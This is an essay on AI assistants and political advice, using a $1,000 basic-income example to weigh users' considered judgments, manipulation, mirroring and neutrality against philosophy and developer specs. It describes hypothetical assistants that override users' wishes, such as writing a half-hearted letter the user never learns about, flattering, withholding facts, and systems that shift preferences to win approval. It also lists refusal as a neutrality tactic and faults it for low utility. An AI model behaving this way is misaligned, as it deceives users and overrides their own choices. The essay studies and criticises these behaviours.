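Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture isn't really a desire for the thing as it is. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would clean the taster's palate between samples and vary the order of the flavors. These precautions make sense even if the tester doesn't know the right answer in advance, because they give the taster a more accurate idea of each flavor. Information likewise gives people a more accurate idea of their options in larger choices. Enoch rejected this defense in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be in such theories.

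An adviser can give considered judgments more weight without settling this dispute. If some things are worth wanting whatever anyone thinks, reflection helps people judge more reliably what those things are. If value depends on desire, Sobel's reply gives a reason to prefer informed desires. Many opinions about policy also depend on facts that hold whatever anyone wants, such as how many people would stop working. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) adds that if disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you could never be mistaken and would have no reason to think further. People who ask an assistant about a contested question usually suspect that they have missed something.

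If reflection matters only because it helps people find the right answer, as the first of these defenses holds, an assistant might do better to follow someone wiser than the user, or its own reasoned view. The argument avoids this consequence only because its first step ties advice to the user's own standards. An assistant can tell the user what it concluded and why, but its conclusion is still not the user's considered judgment.

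### Judging adaptation without disrespect

Calling someone's preference adaptive can be insulting, and it is often wrong. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader criticized development workers and theorists who treat women with such preferences as unable to think for themselves. For example, a woman who eats less than her husband and sons may believe that she deserves less, or she may have worked out that the family depends on the men's wages and that she would suffer most if they fell ill. In the second case, she needs better options more than new beliefs. Khader recommended treating an apparently adaptive preference as a reason to talk with the person about it.

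The same caution applies to a low-income user who opposes the $1,000 payment. An assistant that attributed this opposition to years of low expectations might miss a good reason for it. Some versions of a basic income would replace existing benefits, so a disabled person who receives more than $1,000 a month in aid could lose money.

Khader's own standard is harder to reconcile with the argument's first step. She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. Flourishing is a standard from outside the person's preferences. An outside standard is easier to accept for hunger, which almost everyone agrees is bad, than for tax policy, where people disagree about what a good society looks like. On the $1,000 question, an assistant has no agreed account of flourishing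 to apply, but it can still follow Khader in asking people for their reasons before judging how they came to hold a view.

### Facts and values

Harsanyi thought careful analysis would almost always show that political disagreements among people of goodwill come mainly from different predictions about what policies will do. If so, better evidence should bring such people much closer together. The Dallas weekend gives limited support for this. Both parties became less favorable to a $15 minimum wage but remained far apart on it, perhaps because they still predicted different effects or because they cared about different things.

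Evidence from an experiment with payments of the same size can improve a user's prediction without settling it. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payment reduced recipients' work by about 1.3 hours a week and their labor force participation by 2 percentage points. A user who expected most people to quit their jobs should revise that prediction, but only partly, because the recipients knew the money would stop after three years and nobody's taxes rose to pay for it.

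Yet two people could accept these numbers and still disagree. One might see 1.3 hours of lost work as a waste of public money, and the other as time with a child or a chance to look for a better job. The philosopher A. J. Ayer held that people can argue about moral questions only if they already share some values. Railton replies that the same is true of science, because logic and experience alone don't determine which hypothesis to accept. Even if he is right, an adviser can check a cost estimate against tax records but has no comparable way to check how much an hour of work is worth to society.

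Reflection can still help with questions of value by showing users that two of their values conflict, or that a principle has consequences they don't accept, as with Cindy. But when an informed user has considered these conflicts and still ranks self-reliance above security, an adviser can't treat that ranking as an error just because other informed people disagree.

### When people's values change

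AI researchers face this problem when they decide what an assistant should learn from people. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize what they call the "preferentist" approach, which tries to satisfy people's preferences on the assumption that they adequately represent human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) builds on their critique and objects that current training methods treat preferences as if they were all alike and never changed. Most of the 94 papers it reviews use preferences as a stand-in for values without defining values.

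Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as part of the solution. In principle, an assistant could work out what a user would want if they knew more or thought harder. But some changes in what people want don't come from learning. A new parent may start to care more about security than independence, and an addict may want little except the drug. An assistant can't decide from information alone whether to serve the earlier or the later preference, and if it serves whatever the user currently wants, it may have an incentive to change those wants.

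They therefore propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, not the user's preferences as such. Such an assistant admits its uncertainty about what the user wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It looks for the values behind a request, lets them develop without manipulating them, and respects other people's interests. With a user who called the payment wasteful, it would find out what they think the money should achieve.

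This ideal allows "normatively acceptable" changes in values and forbids manipulation, so someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate such standards. That may be more realistic than it sounds, because people who disagree about a basic income could still agree that an assistant shouldn't hide its cost. *Position* (2026) sides with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and calls for aligning AI with our aspirations instead of our flaws. Negotiators would have more trouble agreeing on how to apply that standard, because one could see a dislike of unconditional cash as a flaw and another could see it as an aspiration.

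*Justice After Identity* (2026) also treats preferences as evidence, not as the final standard. It argues that models should give reasons that hold up when the framing of a question or the identity of the people involved changes. An assistant that gives a young Democrat one argument for the payment and a retired Republican the opposite argument would fail that test, unless their circumstances justified the difference. But the paper warns that alignment itself can create a consensus. If millions of users reflect with the help of the same model, they may agree because of the model's tendencies rather than the merits of the view.

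### What people would think and what they come to think

In the four steps, "views formed under better conditions" could mean views that people have actually formed or views they would form if they had the chance. Harsanyi and Railton mean the views people would form. An assistant that acted on those views would have to predict what the user would conclude, and its prediction might be worse than the user's current opinion.

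In the 2021 poll of young adults, anywhere from 3 to 83 percent of people may have changed sides on the $1,000 grants, so nobody can tell how accurately an assistant would have had to predict their later answers to improve on their first ones. If 3 percent changed sides, people's first answers matched their later ones 97 percent of the time, and an assistant would have had to be right more often than that. If 83 percent did, the first answers matched only 17 percent of the time, and a coin toss would have been more accurate.

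Predictions are also hard for users to challenge. If an assistant says that a user would favor the payment after a weekend of study, the user can't check this without doing the studying. People who have thought something through can give their reasons, notice a weak one and change their minds again. Until they have done that thinking, it isn't clear that the conclusion is theirs by their own standards, as the first step requires.

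Predicted judgments still have some uses. Doctors and families rely on them when a patient is unconscious, and advisers can use them to decide what to say. A doctor who expects that Lonnie would choose water if he knew he was dehydrated should start by telling him that he is dehydrated, and then let him make up his own mind.

Actual reflection doesn't guarantee a better judgment either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system, so a system can satisfy preferences it produced itself. A user who comes to agree with an assistant after ten flattering conversations does hold that view, but didn't form it under better conditions. The argument therefore supports giving extra weight to views that people have actually reached under those conditions. For views they haven't reached, it mainly supports helping them reflect.

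### What "a waste" could mean

The young Democrat who wrote that unconditional cash wastes public money could have meant several things, and the argument applies differently to each.

| Reason for calling the payment a waste | Facts that could change the user's mind | What the facts leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients would spend it badly | What people in cash experiments bought | Which purchases count as bad |
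| People would work less | Measured changes in hours and employment | How much lost work is acceptable |
| Wealthy people would get it too | How much of it taxes would recover from them | Whether it is better to pay everyone or only those in need |
| People should earn public support | How many people in need miss out because of work requirements | Whether support should depend on effort |

The first three opinions probably depend heavily on predictions or on how the program would work, so the user's view after seeing the evidence deserves much more weight than a remark from last month. The fourth is closer to a basic value. Evidence about work requirements might still matter, because someone who wants people to earn their support may not want sick people to lose it. But a well-informed user could still hold the principle.

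The assistant can't tell from the user's remark, party or age which of these reasons they had. Suppose it asks, and the user says that people would stop working. The assistant can then describe the experiment in Texas and Illinois and its limits, along with the payment's cost and the best argument for it. If the user still thinks the payment is a waste, that opinion deserves more weight than their original remark. The fact that most young Democrats approve of the payment is no reason to discount it.

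## When does helping someone reflect become deciding for them?

An assistant that knows a lot about this user might skip the conversation, predict that they would favor the $1,000 payment after reading about the experiment in Texas and Illinois, and treat them as if they already did. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against this in a 1958 lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969).

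Berlin started from the ordinary wish to be one's own master. People who try to master themselves often picture two selves, a rational one that takes the long view and a lower one that gives in to impulse. A reformer may then claim to know what someone needs better than they do, which is sometimes true. Berlin feared the further claim that the person has already chosen what they need, through a "real" self that their everyday self knows nothing about. A reformer who believes this can ignore what the person actually says. Berlin called this claim a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what someone would choose if they were different with what they do choose.

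He was thinking of governments and revolutionary movements, and he accepted that coercing people for the sake of justice or public health is sometimes right. But he wanted those who do it to admit that they are overriding someone.

An assistant has far less power over a user than a state has over its citizens, yet it can make the same mistake. Suppose the young Democrat asks for a letter telling their member of Congress that the payment would waste public money. The assistant predicts that the user would support the payment after more thought, so it writes a half-hearted letter. The user sends a weaker argument than they wanted and never learns why. If the assistant had mentioned that the employment figures might change their mind, the user could have looked at the figures or asked for the letter anyway.

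Berlin's objection would still apply even if the predictions were more accurate, just as a pollster who could forecast every vote correctly would still have no right to fill in people's ballots.

In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor replied to Berlin that people can be mistaken about what matters to them, for example when fear keeps someone from a career they care about. That gives a friend good reason to talk to them about the fear, but not to accept a job for them. An assistant can likewise use its prediction of a user's considered judgment to start a conversation, but whether that counts as help depends on how the assistant conducts it.

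### Ways of influencing an opinion

An assistant respects a user's judgment more when its influence depends on the user's own assessment, so that it would fail if they found the assistant's point false or irrelevant. It also respects their judgment more if they would accept the influence after the assistant told them what it was doing. The table applies both tests to five things an assistant might do.

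| What the assistant does | Does it work through the user's assessment? | Would the user accept it if told? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives reasons | Yes, if the reasons are accurate and the user has time to weigh them | Usually, if they asked for advice |
| Puts certain facts first | Partly, because people tend to give early facts extra weight | Yes, if the order follows their own concerns, but not if its purpose is to steer them |
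| Asks questions | Yes, unless the questions all lead one way | Usually, on the same condition |
| Flatters | No, because praise is not evidence about a policy | Seldom, and knowing about it weakens the effect |
| Withholds facts | No, because nobody can assess what they haven't seen | Sometimes, if they asked for a short answer or agreed to the rule beforehand |

An assistant could misuse the disclosure test by only predicting that the user would accept the influence, which would again be answering for them. It can avoid this by telling the user about the influence. It is easy to tell a user "I began with the cost because you mentioned waste," but hard to tell them "I began with the cost because people who hear it first usually end up opposed."

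An influence can be dishonest even if the reasons given are true. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, count an influence as rational persuasion if the persuader changes someone's attitude only by giving reasons, the person changes it because they recognize those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. In one of their examples, Daphne knows that a shop has closed unexpectedly but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him truthfully that it normally opens at this hour, that it is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has spoken to mentioned a closure. Charles reasons sensibly from what she tells him and wrongly concludes that the shop is open.

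Mitchell and Douglas also discuss a politician who talks about jobs to conservative workers and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group, and tells neither audience about the policies it would dislike. The philosopher Claudia Mills, who invented the example, thought this acceptable because no speech can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician chooses what will win each audience's votes rather than what matters most to it, and so misleads people who expect to hear about whatever concerns them. An assistant can't cover everything either, and it may leave out a minor study to save the user time. But if it leaves out the cost of the payment because the user is a Democrat, it misleads the user as the politician misleads his audiences.

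Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* counts encouraging someone to reflect as persuasion when the aim is to change their beliefs. The question "What would you say to a woman who can't afford to leave a violent husband?" is an argument for a public payment to help her leave. An assistant that asks several such questions and none about taxpayers is steering the user, even if it never states a view.

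Marshall's main argument is that people often keep political beliefs for personal reasons, such as staying close to family, while taking pride in having reasoned their way to them. If a user grew up in a household that despised handouts, an assistant that argues for the payment without considering this is insensitive to what the user would lose by changing their mind. If it tells the user they are just repeating their parents, it insults their reasoning. If it quietly picks arguments their father would like, to make changing sides feel safer, it manipulates them. Marshall admits that the psychological evidence calls for caution but thinks persuasion is often still justified. Informed consent can remove the disrespect entirely, so a user who asks an assistant to challenge their view has little reason to complain when it does.

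### Hearing the other side, and being kept from it

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who can't answer the other side's reasons have no ground for preferring their own opinion. He thought they should hear those reasons from opponents who believe them and defend them in earnest, not only from their own teachers, who present them in their own way and attach a refutation.

An assistant that argues for the payment in one conversation and against it in the next is not an opponent of that kind. It may also present a group's case as outsiders imagine it, as models often do when they imitate groups. But it can quote people who believe what they argue. For the $1,000 question, these could include the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who has defended a basic income for decades, and Robert Greenstein, an American anti-poverty advocate who fears that it would replace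 programs poor people depend on. Mill also thought that where an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine them and supply the best arguments a skilled devil's advocate could find, which an assistant can certainly do.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended the opposite practice in some settings. His 1991 article *Epistemic Paternalism* discusses controlling what people hear so that they form more accurate beliefs. Bondy (2024) defines such paternalism roughly as interfering in other people's inquiry for their own benefit, so that they know or understand more. One of Goldman's clearest examples, according to *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Value*, is how American courts limit the evidence in criminal trials. Judges often keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury, even though those crimes may be relevant.

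People who overreact to a piece of evidence can form more accurate beliefs without it. Suppose a jury thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, and learning of an earlier conviction should multiply the odds of guilt by 1.5, which raises the probability from 50 to 60 percent. If jurors overreact and multiply the odds by 5, they end up at 83 percent, which is 23 points too high. Had they not learned of the conviction, they would have been only 10 points too low.

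An assistant might use the same reasoning to leave a true story of someone who received cash and drank himself to death out of a conversation about the payment, because users could give the story far too much weight. But the rules of evidence are public, and lawyers for both sides can argue about what a judge excludes, while the assistant's user doesn't know that anything is missing. Telling the story along with figures on how common such cases are might not fully correct the overreaction, but it would hide nothing from the user.

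Berlin noticed that Mill had combined two claims, that interference is bad in itself and that freedom helps people find the truth. He wrote that the connection between them is at best empirical. If Goldman is right that juries can reach more accurate verdicts when some evidence is withheld, the second claim fails in that setting. That doesn't refute the first claim, because people can reasonably object when someone controls their information without asking, even if their beliefs improve. This objection doesn't apply when a user asks an assistant to leave out anecdotes.

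### When reasons come too soon

Even offering someone accurate and complete reasons can be an imposition. Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their ability to reason, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make.

Mitchell and Douglas illustrate this with Bertha, who has just learned she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, presents excellent arguments for one choice before Bertha has had time to think. Alice could have waited for Bertha to ask. A close friend would also have more standing to speak, because she would probably know what Bertha values. Mitchell and Douglas think it can be even more disrespectful to argue after Bertha has made a firm decision, since this suggests Bertha made the wrong one.

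An assistant usually has a better excuse than Alice, because the user has asked it something. But someone who asks for help wording a letter hasn't asked for a debate about its contents. Timing also matters. Tsai recommends that teachers introducing a philosophical idea hold back their own view at first, so that students can engage with the reasons directly. A user who reads the assistant's verdict in the first line may spend the rest of the conversation reacting to it.

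An assistant can also show distrust of users by withholding its opinion. If a user asks for its conclusion and it refuses because people might defer to it, its developers have decided that users can't handle an opinion. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, considers engaging people in persuasion an essential way of recognizing that they can reason. On that view, never arguing with a user would also be disrespectful.

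*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, agrees that giving reasons can be objectionable but argues that the wrong lies in going against the person's will. This explanation suits assistants better than one based on distrust, because users can say whether they want an argument, while it is doubtful that a language model can distrust anyone. An assistant can therefore avoid much of the problem by asking whether the user wants its view, or the best objection, and waiting for an answer.

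### Does later approval justify the influence?

People are often grateful for influence they resisted at the time, such as when a teacher insisted they rewrite an essay. This suggests judging an assistant by whether users eventually approve of how it influenced them.

*Constructive Alignment* turns the idea into a formal condition on a system's behavior:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened between the person and the system, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied they are when they look back with those preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the condition allows. Dissatisfaction is high if they would have preferred a readily available alternative to what happened. The condition would hold for a user who disliked hearing objections to their view but is glad of them a month later, and would fail for one who enjoyed months of agreement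 and came to regret it.

The system can change θ_T, the standard the person uses to judge it. Suppose an assistant flatters the user into supporting the payment and persuades them that the payment's critics are heartless. Looking back, the user is pleased to have escaped a cruel opinion, so D is close to zero. The user regrets manipulation only when it doesn't fully succeed, so their later approval can't be used to distinguish successful manipulation from good teaching.

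Besides approval, *Constructive Alignment* uses limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor. But speed is a poor sign of manipulation. Someone who learns that the payment costs ten times what they thought may reasonably change their mind in a minute, and flattery can work slowly. The proposed measure also compares expected preferences. If these are ratings, an assistant equally likely to push a user's rating up or down by 3 points leaves the expected rating unchanged, so the measured influence is zero.

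A further condition is that a system should not, on average, increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This rules out winning approval with lies, but it can still allow telling the truth selectively. An assistant that corrected only one of two offsetting mistakes would meet the condition, even if the user's opinion became less sound as a result.

Approval is better evidence when the person knows how they were influenced. If a user learns that the assistant chose every example to favor the payment, reads the examples it left out, and still supports the payment, they have tested their opinion in a way the flattered user has not. Even then, months of persuasion may have affected how they read those examples.

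### Preferences that the system can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem with a mathematical model. Ordinarily in such models, a system chooses actions, the world changes in response, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Here the person's reward function can change too, partly because of what the system does. Designers then have to decide which scores count, since a person may score the same action differently before and after it.

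In their simplest example, a system either exposes Bob to conspiracy theories or does nothing in each round. Bob initially scores exposure at −100, but being exposed turns him into a believer, who scores further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three rounds give these totals.

| Whose scores count | Expose Bob every round | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
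| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | 0 |

A system that maximizes Bob's final approval will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. So will one that maximizes the total of his satisfaction in each round, if there are at least three rounds. Carroll and colleagues compare standard preference training to judging by final preferences, because raters score a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

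Using Bob's initial preferences as the standard protects him here, but only because they were sensible. If he had started out as a believer, the system would keep exposing him even if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

Most readers will feel that Bob's original self should decide. But the numbers would be the same for a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and many people would side with that child's later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not reveal which influence is legitimate. Deciding that requires a moral judgment about how the change came about.

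"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and finds that every rule can either reward bad influence or make a system too cautious to be useful. Under one of these rules, the designer picks a single set of preferences as correct and judges everything by it. A designer who wanted an assistant to serve the user's predicted considered judgment would be using this rule, and would have to justify choosing those preferences. Even the right choice wouldn't prevent every bad result. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that helped him achieve this ambition would turn him into someone who rejects it.

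The most cautious of the eight rules allows only behavior that every version of the person, before and after any possible influence, would consider at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the assistant can only do nothing. The rule may allow more with the $1,000 payment. Whether users end up for or against it, they could be glad to have seen accurate cost figures and the best case on each side. But a user who came to support the payment might not be glad that an assistant had pushed them to oppose it, or vice versa. So the rule may allow an assistant to inform the user but forbid it from trying to lead them to a particular verdict.

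### Mirroring is also an influence

Mirroring a user's opinions risks locking in the preferences they started with, even though an assistant that agrees with the user isn't trying to change anything. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on what he wanted at the beginning. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he would have come to question them on his own. In the political experiments, too, agreeable assistants made people more certain of their opinions.

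When an assistant follows the user's group instead, it repeats more of what Berlin described. He noted that thinkers often enlarge the "real" self into something beyond the individual, such as a tribe, a church or a state, and treat its will as the true will of its members. If the assistant gives the young Democrat the party's majority view after they have called the payment a waste, it replaces their opinion with the group's. The assistant makes no claim about a truer self, and the user can still argue, but they will have trouble doing so if they don't know their opinion has been replaced.

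Unannounced mirroring does badly on the tests in the table. A user can weigh a reason for the payment, but not the undisclosed fact that the assistant chose its side from a saved note. Disclosing the mirroring by saying "I'm telling you this because you're a Democrat" would offend many people. Helping a user reflect also carries risks, but an assistant can do it openly and still be effective.

### One adviser for millions of people

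A friend who argues for the payment over dinner may be biased, but other friends have different biases, and many of these offset each other. When millions of people consult the same assistant, it can bias them all in the same direction. Suppose 49 million voters favor a policy, 51 million oppose it, and half of all voters use one assistant. If it persuades 4 in every 100 of its users to switch from opposition to support, 2 million people change sides and the policy gains a majority. This could happen without any pushy conversations, and a user who examined their own would probably find nothing wrong with it.

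*On Epistemic Domination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes control over the flow of evidence as a substantial form of power, because it affects what others believe. Newspapers and broadcasters have long had some of this power, but outsiders can check what they publish more easily than they can check an assistant's private conversations. Mitchell and Douglas point out that the internet also lets persuaders reach huge numbers of people quickly and choose exactly whom to address. A friend, by contrast, has to persuade people one at a time, hears their objections, and has to maintain a relationship with them afterwards.

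Scale matters even when the influence is good for each person. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the group's work less varied. Helping people reflect on politics could similarly make their thinking less varied, leaving fewer people to notice what an assistant's usual examples miss. *Constructive Alignment* proposes stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so an assistant used by millions might have to avoid nudges that would be harmless from a friend.

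The concern remains even if the developer means well. Berlin observed that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of personal freedom, though they would still have no say in who ruled them. An assistant's users may likewise be free to accept or reject everything it tells them but have no say in which facts it puts first for everyone.

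## Can a balanced answer be neutral, and what do developers and governments ask for?

A balanced answer seems to avoid most of the problems with influencing people. The assistant doesn't have to guess what the user thinks or would think after a weekend of study. A Democrat and a Republican who ask about the $1,000 payment can get the same text, which outsiders can check. Several large developers have adopted a similar policy for political questions. But someone still has to decide what the answer includes, and supporters and opponents of the payment may disagree about that too.

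### Positions, space and words

The simplest answer about a basic income gives two sides, for and against. That puts an anti-poverty advocate such as Robert Greenstein on the same side as people who want to cut the programs he defends. Adding more positions, such as a smaller payment to poor households or a job guarantee, fixes this but requires a cutoff for which positions to include. A rule that includes every position held by at least 10 percent of the public would leave out most new ideas, and someone would have to decide which public to count. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum wanted chatbots to draw on both national and international perspectives, but on many topics the two would produce different lists of positions.

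Deciding how much space to give each side is no easier. If the answer has 300 words of argument, equal treatment gives each side 150. If space follows national opinion, supporters get 135 words, because 45 percent of adults in Pew's survey favored the payment. If it follows opinion among Democrats, 66 percent of whom favored it, supporters get 198. This last split would look balanced to the young Democrat, even though it mirrors their party's opinion by word count.

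Word choice can also make an answer less neutral. "Income floor", "dividend" and "handout" can all describe the same $1,000. For decades, Americans answering the General Social Survey have been much more likely to say that the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". A plainer term such as "monthly payment" is sometimes available, but on abortion both "fetus" and "unborn child" will strike some readers as taking sides.

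Some answers are still more slanted than others. A useful check, according to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is whether each side would recognize and support the model's account of its views. An answer that presents opponents of the payment as people who dislike the poor fails this check, however many words it gives them.

### When equal treatment misleads

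Equal space can also misrepresent the evidence. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined how leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Slightly more than half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. A reader could easily have concluded that climate scientists were evenly split.

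Stating how much support each position has may only partly solve the problem. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, participants saw how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with a claim. When he added a comment from one economist on each side, participants perceived less agreement among the experts.

A better approach is to separate the parts of a question. The payment's cost before savings follows from multiplication, so "critics say it would cost trillions" would present arithmetic as opinion. How many recipients would stop working is a question for evidence such as the experiment in Texas and Illinois. Whether the payment is worth some lost work is a question of values, and the assistant can present the sides evenly there without treating the first two questions as equally open.

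### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no assistant can be fully neutral. Moderate views are political positions too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger, and neutrality is itself based on values such as tolerance. Models also learn from slanted text and ratings. Because they generate text partly at random, even a model that is neutral on average can give a slanted reply.

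Some of these arguments are weaker than others. The point that moderate views are political is a good objection to an assistant that always recommends the middle position, but a balanced answer recommends nothing. An assistant can also be committed to tolerance and still treat supporters and opponents of a basic income alike. The decisions about which positions to include, how much space to give them and which words to use are harder to avoid. Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up on neutrality, and they cite the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that it "can be a matter of degree".

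Some evidence suggests that people with different politics can recognize those degrees of neutrality. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. If neutrality depended entirely on the reader's politics, the two groups should have disagreed about the direction of the bias. Many models could also take a more neutral stance when prompted, and more users trusted the resulting answers, although users may trust an answer that doesn't deserve it.

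According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. It would also be undesirable in an assistant. A user who learns what the payment costs may turn against it, and an answer guaranteed to change nobody's opinion would be useless to someone trying to form one. Neutrality of aim, which means trying to favor no side, is a more sensible goal for developers, but nobody can fully verify their intentions, so outsiders have to judge the assistant's answers instead.

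Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality and rate each for utility, safety, clarity, fairness to viewpoints and user agency (the user's control over what they see). The table shows their techniques applied to the $1,000 question and the qualities on which they mark each one down.

| Technique | What happens with the $1,000 question | Marked down for |
|---|---|---|
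| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Utility, user agency |
| Avoidance | It explains what a basic income is and stops | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whatever it knows about the user | User agency |
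| Reflective neutrality | The user gets a model whose bias matches their own | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's general bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | The public can choose among models with different slants | Safety, clarity |

Reflective neutrality is mirroring under another name. It conflicts directly with uniform neutrality, which Fisher and colleagues define as

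M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L)

Here M is the model's response to a question x, and K and L are two sets of information about the user. If K is "Democrat, 24" and L is "Republican, 70", the two responses should be about the same.

Reflective neutrality gets a good rating for user agency, but that rating depends on the user choosing to have the assistant match their bias. The user hasn't made that choice when the assistant infers their bias from a saved note.

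According to *Embracing Contradiction*, Fisher and colleagues also tested their framework on nine existing models with 7,314 political queries. Refusals scored 100 percent for safety but poorly for utility, while presenting several views was fair but risked overloading the reader. The perfect safety score means little, because a refusal contains nothing for a grader to object to. Fisher and colleagues note that a refusal could keep minorities from learning their rights. They suggest choosing the technique to fit the query, since "Where can I vote?" needs a direct answer rather than a survey of opinion.

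### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told models to emphasize the best-supported positions on factual questions. On moral questions such as euthanasia, models were to describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but they were to call fundamental human rights violations such as slavery wrong. Where there were several significant views, models were to give the strongest arguments for each and allocate attention according to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support".

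A belief can be widely accepted even when the evidence is against it. Some questions are also hard to place in these categories. Dozens of countries criminalize same-sex relationships, while people in many others consider the freedom to have them a basic right. A model treats the matter as an open moral question if it presents both views evenly, and as settled if it condemns the laws.

OpenAI makes objectivity a default that people can change. A user can write "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" and get an argument for taxes. Businesses that build products on the models have similar freedom. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks whether it believes in affirmative action is told "No" and may never learn of the instruction. OpenAI is stricter about its own product. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes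 a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

Two of the 2025 rules come close to prohibiting mirroring. Under the rule on sycophancy, the model shouldn't change its stance just to agree with an opinion the user has stated, and under the other, it shouldn't show preference based on demographic details when helping users make decisions. A note that reads "Democrat" might fall under neither rule, because it states no opinion on the payment and a party may not count as a demographic detail. In the 2026 article, OpenAI closes most of that gap by explaining that only explicit instructions can override objectivity, which shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". A saved note isn't an instruction, so by this standard a model that gives the young Democrat their party's answer is malfunctioning.

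OpenAI released the current edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the guidance around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how conversations and memories should shape a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. Remembering that a user likes to see costs first is harmless, but treating party membership as a preference for hearing a particular conclusion is mirroring.

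*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the Model Spec with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a user whose stated opinion conflicts with the party affiliation saved in the assistant's memory.

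OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 clarification of how assistants should handle questions with false or unsupported premises, where a merely balanced reply could spread the error. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI promises that personalization settings for tone and style "don't change the facts". That promise doesn't rule out choosing which facts to mention, but the 2025 edition counts selective emphasis and omission as ways of steering users, and forbids them when the model is pursuing an agenda of its own.

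### Anthropic and other developers

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets similar defaults for Anthropic's general-purpose models. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training. Claude should lean toward balanced information on political questions and, like most professionals who deal with the public, not volunteer its opinions. It should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and prefer neutral terms. Businesses may change these defaults within limits.

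In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to help people reflect in ways they would endorse and see more truly "by their own lights", which balance alone would not achieve. They treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects the person would be upset to discover. This is close to the disclosure test and has the same weakness if Claude only predicts the user's reaction.

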